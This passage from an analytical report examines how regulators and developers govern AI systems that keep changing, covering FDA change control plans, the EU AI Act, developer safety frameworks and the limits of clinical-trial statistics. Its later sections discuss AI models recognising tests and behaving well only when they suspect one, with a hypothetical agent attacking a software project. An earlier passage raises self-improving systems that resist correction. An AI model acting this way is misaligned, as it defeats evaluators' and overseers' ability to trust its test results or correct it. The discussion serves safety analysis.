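Changes to the plan generally need authorisation too, so a manufacturer can't widen the margin after a change narrowly fails to meet it. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer doesn't have to make a planned change.

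The guidance is not binding, although the statute is. A binding regulation, the eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, also covers software that takes measurements from medical images. It requires manufacturers to document the planned changes and how they will test them, and to give users a version history and a summary of current performance.

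### An update to a lung-scan device

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors sometimes have to confirm by surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised it together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe Fibresolve's second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Several of them work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

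The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to the first version if any of these is missing. The protocol allowed sensitivity and specificity to fall by at most ten percentage points each, and tested each at a one-sided significance level of 5%. The new version also had to meet the original device's targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity.

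Both versions read the scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed easily. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published figures imply that the new one was right about eight of them. If the two were equally good, the new one would do at least this well about 5% of the time. The data therefore show convincingly that version 2 is not much worse, but only suggest that it is better.

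A ten-point margin is wide for a device that detects 41% of cases, because a successor could miss almost a quarter of the patients the device now catches and still be acceptable. If a candidate's true sensitivity were five points lower than the first version's, and the two disagreed on 10% of the patients with the disease, the candidate would have about a 40% chance of passing.

The manufacturer had also validated version 1 on these 300 patients. Neither version was trained on them, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an independent validation. They argue that using a locked set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. That trade-off is reasonable for a single update, but if versions 3 to 10 are all tested on the same 300 patients, the developers will have more and more opportunity to fit the device to them.

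### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, as reported by Eglovitch, 2026, in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues consider the low use a missed opportunity and could not identify what holds manufacturers back.

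Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had plans. According to Dabek and colleagues, the first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, but the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) gives February 2023 as the starting date for a device type defined by having such a plan. Inconsistent records may partly explain these differences. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, and for nine of them the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary.

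Most of the changes in those 34 plans involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. The number of devices with such plans is rising, with 22 of the 34 cleared in 2025 alone. But none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA such details in confidence, but hospitals and patients can't check them.

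Some companies would prefer to supervise themselves. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, supported a petition to exempt several types of device from review before sale if the manufacturer had assessed the risks and planned its own monitoring. The FDA refused in April 2026 and pointed to change control plans instead, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Its best evidence came from one category of diagnostic software. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every submission in that category that it eventually cleared, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those manufacturers had already brought a similar device through review. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a faulty update, because for many suspicious mammograms only a biopsy can show whether the patient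 has cancer.

### How far official plans control accumulated errors

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This is stricter than most gates in the agent experiments and prevents the simplest form of bio-creep, but it is weaker than Feng, Emerson and Simon's BAC policy, which compares a candidate with every version adopted so far.

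Suppose the margin is five points, the original device has a sensitivity of 70%, and an early update raises it to 80%. Later updates could take it to 76%, 72% and 68%. Each is within five points of the version before it, and 68% is within five points of the original, so all three could pass both comparisons. BAC's rule would have stopped the decline at 76%, because 72% is eight points below the best earlier version.

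Manufacturers have to specify statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each planned change, but the FDA does not ask them for an error budget, which would limit the probability of a bad update over the whole series. The guidance does not rule out a plan that tests a new candidate every month at the 5% level, although a reviewer might object to it. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about a reused test set, but it does not prescribe a method.

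If a test fails, the manufacturer must normally record the failure and keep the old version. But it may test again if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if, say, some image files were damaged. Wu and colleagues would still count the failed attempt against the error budget.

Congress also prevented a series of unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for the next product. Most AI devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a plan, the statute requires comparing the new device with the older one as it was before any planned changes. Once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a new submission, however, that version can serve as the comparator.

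Supervision after release is less developed. In 2019, the FDA expected manufacturers to report periodically on their updates and how well the devices performed. The final guidance relies mostly on the manufacturer's own records and monitoring. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs more powers to oversee AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

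### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for all "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

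Article 43(4) applies the definition to systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system or its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must explain how the system will continue to comply. A bank could therefore describe a monthly retraining procedure once and follow it without a new assessment each month. Another article requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, as in the loan example in the previous section.

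The Act differs from the American plan mainly in who gives approval. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The bank would therefore write its own rule of change and decide whether the rule is good enough. Authorities can later demand the documentation and impose fines, which for a large company can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For medical devices that need outside certification, an independent organisation also checks whether the device meets the AI requirements. The Act sets no error rate for a series of changes.

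As adopted, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval, which excludes systems that learn during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can retrain a model on the ground but must then show that the new version is safe.

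The safety targets explain much of this caution. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, and would have to start again with every new version. Engineers therefore rely on analysing a fixed design, which a system that changes during flight doesn't have. A runtime shield could make learning acceptable in some functions, because engineers would have to certify only the shield and the fallback controller.

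### What AI developers promise

In the United States, no regulator approves a plan of changes for a general-purpose language model before its release. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that, even among medical devices, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any based on generative AI. Developers instead publish their own safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

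Such a framework needs a rule for when a changed model requires new tests. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second trigger is useful against gradual change, because a developer can't avoid it by making every step small. But six months is a long time for a system that could change every few hours, and neither trigger limits how often the tests may miss a danger.

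Some frameworks also cover AI that speeds up AI development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds. A model reached the "High" level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached the "Critical" level if it could fully automate AI research, or if, for several months, it allowed one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. At the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

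These commitments differ from a change control plan mainly in who can amend them. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, its board approved changes after consulting a trust that Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that holding back alone might not make the world safer. But this exception lets a company loosen its rules when competition gives it the most reason to break them.

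A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can still weaken their frameworks under this law, as long as they publish and justify the change.

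### Proposals to ban self-improvement

Some scientists and campaigners want a ban instead. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a less drastic bill that would bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

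Supporters of a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, argue that no existing test can show the process will stay safe. Each version influences the next, so an undetected fault could spread to all later versions. The process might also move too fast for people to review. And if it produced a system that resisted correction, no regulator could order a recall.

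Critics reply that nobody can draw a clear line around the banned activity. Programmers already use AI to write the software that trains new models, and a hospital's model that is automatically retrained every month is in some sense improving itself. A broad ban would stop these uses too, and a narrow one would be easy to evade. Critics also argue that countries without a ban would overtake those with one, and that the banned methods could help researchers find and repair unsafe behaviour.

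Enforcement would be harder than for medical devices. The FDA's power depends on a manufacturer wanting to sell something, but a company could let a model improve itself for months before releasing anything. An effective ban would therefore need inspectors with access to the company's computers and records.

The Beijing group proposed allowing self-improvement with human approval. The value of such a conditional ban would depend on how the approval works. A company that released new versions as often as Cursor says it can would need so many approvals that reviewers would soon have time for little more than reading a summary, possibly one written by the system itself.

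## Where the comparison with clinical trials fails

Most of the statistics behind pre-committed gates come from clinical trials. One difference is that a drug stays the same chemical throughout a trial, while software may change a hundred times in the same period.

### Each version helps produce the next

Showing in a trial that a drug works does not change the drug, but a new version of an agent, once adopted by the gate, may write the next candidate, choose the examples that candidate learns from and generate the records used to judge it. As Sengupta explains, when an agent breaks a theorem's assumptions, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion, though the conclusion may still hold.

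This objection has a good answer for false adoptions. Once the developer has frozen the candidate and drawn fresh test cases, the candidate's history cannot affect how lucky it is on those cases. Wu and colleagues' error budget therefore holds even if the incumbent wrote the candidate.

This guarantee does not cover the score the agent eventually reaches after a series of changes. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and could adopt either of two changes. One raises the score to 64% but makes the harness so complicated that further changes hardly help, and the agent stalls at 66%. The other raises the score to only 62% but makes later improvements easier, so the agent eventually reaches 80%. If the first change is proposed first, the gate correctly adopts it, and the agent ends up 14 points lower than it could have.

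A Gödel machine was supposed to avoid this by comparing the whole future after a rewrite with the future without it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't make this comparison. They add that restoring an old version may not recover the resources spent or the opportunities missed because of the rewrite.

Trial statisticians have not solved this problem either. Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2023), in *Online error rate control for platform trials*, note that earlier results influence which later comparisons take place, but they left this out of their simulations because including it would be highly complex. A developer can reduce the risk by maintaining several lines of development, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive, but no statistical test can show that the best line is among them.

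### Trials that run for years

An ordinary trial ends after a known number of analyses, while a series of software changes may have no planned end. The same is true of some platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol and let treatments join or leave while the trial runs. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, began in October 2005 with five treatments and a control group on standard hormone therapy. More treatments joined from 2011 onwards, and more than 10,000 men had enrolled by the time recruitment ended in 2023, according to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*. Griessbach, Schönenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics, Progression, and Output of Randomized Platform Trials*, found 127 platform trials, 13 of which had no planned end.

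Few platform trials limit the total probability of error, though. Only eight of the 127 reported a correction for testing several treatments. FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a draft guideline, generally does not recommend one for different drugs. Its reasons are that separate trials of those drugs would not correct for each other, and that the expected number of false positives is the same whether the trials are separate or combined. Sharing a control group does make errors cluster, because every drug looks better if the control patients happen to do badly. Compared with separate trials, the chance of at least one false positive is lower, but the chance of several is higher.

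The FDA makes an exception to its general rule when a trial tests several doses or formulations of one drug. It wants a limit on the total error in such trials because they ask closely related questions about the same molecule. European regulators have taken a similar view. Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues (2026), in *The use of complex clinical trials*, reviewed confidential advice on 29 trials. In one case, the regulators said that treatments do not count as independent if they work in the same way or are different doses of the same therapy. Successive versions of a model are much more like doses of one drug than like rival drugs from different companies, so a developer can't cite platform trials as a reason to test every version at the 5% level.

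In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, testing 20 ineffective treatments, each at the 2.5% significance level and without a correction, produced at least one false positive up to 40% of the time. They also recalculated the first seven published results of the STAMPEDE trial as if it had limited its total error from the start, allowing for up to 20 treatments.

| Method, with an alpha of 2.5% | Treatments that pass | Level for the next test |
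|---|---|---|
| No correction | Docetaxel, docetaxel with zoledronic acid, abiraterone | 2.5% |
| Equal shares for 20 tests | Abiraterone | 0.13% |
| LOND, which raises the level after successes | Abiraterone | 0.25% |
| LORD, a form of alpha-investing | None | 0.01% |

Docetaxel's p-value of 0.006 is not significant under any of the three corrections, although the drug later became a standard treatment for prostate cancer that has spread. The recalculation ignores the trial's interim analyses, but it illustrates why companies resist such corrections. A company can always test its own drug in its own trial without a correction, but a software developer who runs every test in the series can't use that reason to skip one.

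Researchers running a platform trial also have to choose which control patients to compare each drug with. Suppose control patients average 50 on a health scale during the first two years of a trial and 60 during the next two, because ordinary care has improved. Patients given a worthless drug that joins after two years also average 60. If they are compared with all the control patients, half from each period, the control average is 55 and the drug seems five points better than no drug. The FDA therefore prefers to compare a drug only with control patients who could have received it at the time. Earlier control patients are called non-concurrent controls, and only ten of Griessbach and colleagues' 127 trials planned to use them.

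*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) analyses a way to correct the earlier scores. The method measures the change over time with a second treatment that was in the trial throughout. If that treatment's average rose from 55 to 65, the method adds ten points to the earlier control patients' average, which brings it to the correct 60. With groups of equal size, the earlier patients then get a quarter of the weight, and the variance of the control estimate falls by 25%. The correction works only if time affects every group equally. If the second treatment's average had risen by only five points while the control average rose by ten, the method would put the earlier control patients at 55, and the worthless drug would seem 1.25 points better than the control.

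Software developers can mostly avoid this problem. A patient can't be in both groups at once, but two versions of a model can process the same case on the same day, so developers don't need to rely on last year's scores. A subtler problem remains because a system's abilities affect who uses it. An agent that can't write programs attracts few programmers, so cases collected from its users would barely test a successor's ability to write them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar concern in a clinical trial, where regulators worried that adding a treatment would change which patients enrolled.

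Platform trials help least with the chain of comparisons. Only three of the 127 trials had replaced their common control treatment, and the FDA wants sponsors to get its agreement before doing so. A gate, by contrast, replaces its control with every adoption. Platform trials are also small, with a median of five arms in total, whereas Cursor's release schedule could produce about 1,750 versions a year. Platform trials show that a trial can run for a long time without a planned end, but not how to keep a long chain of replacements safe. European guidance cannot yet help with this. EMA's *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022) called for a paper to help sponsors plan such trials, and Nguyen and colleagues still described the agency's guidance as pending in April 2026.

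### Harms that nobody listed

Researchers running a clinical trial name a few endpoints in advance, such as deaths within five years. A general-purpose agent can delete a customer's files, send a password to a stranger or persuade somebody of a falsehood, and no list of its possible failures will be complete.

Clinical trials also track harms that their endpoints don't measure. Doctors record adverse events whether or not anyone expected them, a monitoring committee reads the reports, and the FDA weighs the whole safety record before approving a drug. Developers can do the same by logging an agent's actions and having people check samples for any kind of trouble. This works for common harms that somebody notices, but an agent's harms can be harder to notice than a drug's. A patient with a rash will probably tell a doctor, while a leaked password may go unnoticed for months.

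A rare disaster won't show up in an average score. On a scale from 0 to 1, destroying a company's records counts as no worse than getting a sum wrong. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

Developers can instead count disasters separately and reject any candidate that causes one during testing. If the true probability of a disaster is p, the probability of n independent trials without one is

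(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. In Wu and colleagues' numerical experiment, for example, the statistical gate made no false adoptions in 2,000 runs. By this rule, the true share of runs with a false adoption could still be as high as 0.15%, and the slightly more cautious formula in their paper gives 0.19%.

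A developer needs about three million trials without a disaster to show that disasters happen less than once in a million tasks. If one disaster occurs, the number rises to about 4.7 million. At ten cents a run, three million trials cost $300,000, and the developer has to repeat them for each version because any change can introduce a new fault. Monthly updates over five years would require 180 million trials. To be 95% confident in all 60 results together, the developer would need about 425 million.

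Even one in a million is not always rare enough. At that rate, Cursor's Tab model would still fail about 400 times a day.

Drug trials, like tests of AI systems, can't detect very rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. Regulators approve drugs despite this uncertainty and watch for rarer harms afterwards. This works because the drug does not change, so after ten years millions of people may have taken the same molecule. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a month would need 30 months to complete three million tasks, but if it is updated monthly, each version is in use for only one month. Experience with earlier versions is relevant only if the new version behaves like them, and nobody can yet prove this for a neural network.

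Developers can run many fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose only one task in 1,000 lets an agent delete files. If the agent passes 3,000 tests in which it could delete files, it probably deletes them wrongly in less than one in 1,000 such situations, and so in less than one in a million tasks overall. A runtime shield that blocks unapproved deletions would be better still. But both methods require somebody to have thought of the danger first. For harms that nobody has thought of, medicine offers little beyond starting with a few people and watching them closely.

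### Tests that the model recognises

Some patients behave differently because they know they are in a trial. Patients in both groups know this, so most of the effect cancels out when the groups are compared. In double-blind trials, patients also don't know which treatment they are taking. The FDA's draft describes trials of three drugs in which each patient takes either one drug and two placebos, or three placebos.

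At a gate, the candidate and the incumbent also take the same test, so one might expect the effect to cancel out there too. It does so only if both versions recognise the test equally often, and a more capable successor may recognise it more often. Suppose two versions of an agent behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a safety rule in real use | 10% | 20% |
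| Recognises the test | 20% | 90% |
| Breaks a safety rule in the test | 8% | 2% |

The candidate is twice as dangerous as the incumbent but appears four times as safe. Adding more test cases would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong result.

Language models can detect signs of a test, such as an invented company or a password left in an obvious place, and some have written in their reasoning that they suspected one. But this suspicion does not necessarily change what a model does.

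Suppose an agent attacks a software project during a test. The evaluators replay the scenario and tell the agent that the project belongs to a real person, and it attacks just as often. Either it does not believe them or its behaviour does not depend on thinking the target is fictional. If a newer version attacks less often but mentions being tested more often, it may be safer, or it may attack less only because it recognises the test.

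When a model recognises that it is being tested, passing the test may be much weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but suspects 96% of them and would never misbehave in those. Only the other 120 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the 3/n bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. This is a worst case, because some models behave the same whether or not they suspect a test. But developers can't work out the right correction by counting the tests in which the model wrote that it was suspicious, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

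One remedy is to build tests from real sessions, with the original files, interruptions and spelling mistakes. Another is to have people check a random sample of the agent's real work. These checks give the most direct evidence about real use, but people find a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. That may be acceptable for a badly written email but not for a large payment to a stranger.

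None of this affects the Sichuan laboratory's model, which turns a bacterial spectrum into a probability and cannot detect when it is being tested. The comparison with a drug holds for such models. A gate for agents built on language models needs evidence that they behave the same way in use as in the test, and trial statistics provides no method for obtaining it.

### When a successor outgrows its test

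A test can also become inadequate because the system has become more capable. Suppose people grading an agent's programs catch 90% of the incumbent's faulty programs but only half of the candidate's, because the candidate's mistakes are subtler. If 80% of the incumbent's programs and 76% of the candidate's are correct, their measured scores are 82% and 88%. The candidate passes even though it is worse, and grading more programs would not help.

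New abilities can cause the same problem. A safety test for a model that only writes text may be adequate until a successor can run commands on a computer. The old test would still give a result, but it would cover only a small part of what the system could do.

Some measures used in clinical trials have also become less useful as treatments improved. Early trials of HIV drugs counted AIDS-related illnesses and deaths. When combinations of drugs began to work well, these events became so rare that researchers switched to measuring the amount of virus in the blood. They first had to gather evidence from many trials that less virus meant better health, and regulators had to accept it. The change took years, and no single company could have made it alone.

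A pre-committed gate whose test can never change will therefore eventually approve systems on evidence that no longer means much. Letting the developer revise the test weakens the commitment, because whenever a promising candidate fails, the developer can argue that the test is out of date, and will sometimes be right.

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise called CHASE, in which the test can grow under a fixed rule. They are concerned with shortcuts that work on every task in a benchmark, including the hidden ones. In one collection of US Treasury documents, for instance, 95.2% of the statements that give a unit, such as millions of dollars, come right before a table. An agent that always looks for units right before a table will also do well on hidden questions about these documents, but it may fail on documents with a different layout.

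In each round of CHASE, one agent edits the harness and a second agent, the Challenger, tries to make any resulting improvement disappear. The Challenger can change only how the tasks are presented, for example by renaming files or reordering the fields in a tool's output. Programs check that the tasks and answers have stayed the same. If a new format shrinks the improvement, and does so again on fresh tasks, that format becomes a permanent part of the test. Later versions of the harness must keep their gains in that format too, within a set tolerance.

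On 21 programming tasks, the harness from a competing method gained 8.57 percentage points over the original, but only 3.81 after a change of format. The CHASE harness kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. This is weak evidence, because the competing method's loss of 4.76 points equals one task out of 21. The result was clearer on an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts, where the CHASE harness scored 38.3% and the competing one 18.3% after the shortcuts were removed.

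Adding requirements does not weaken the commitment, because an extra format can only make the test harder to pass and can't rescue a candidate that has failed. But the tasks stay the same, so once a version solves all of them in every format, the test can't measure further improvement. A test that only grows also keeps any errors in its original answer key, and each new format is another chance for a good candidate to fail by bad luck.

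People eventually have to replace the tasks. A developer can commit in advance to when this will happen, for example once the incumbent scores above 90%, and rule out revisions while a candidate is being tested. The earlier safeguards for changing an evaluator also apply, including approval by someone other than the proposer. But nobody can specify in advance which tasks will challenge a system that does not exist yet, so with each revision the guarantee depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the new test. The people who changed the HIV trials had years to make that judgement. While validating a new test, a company that releases a new version every five hours would have to stop releasing or keep using the old test.
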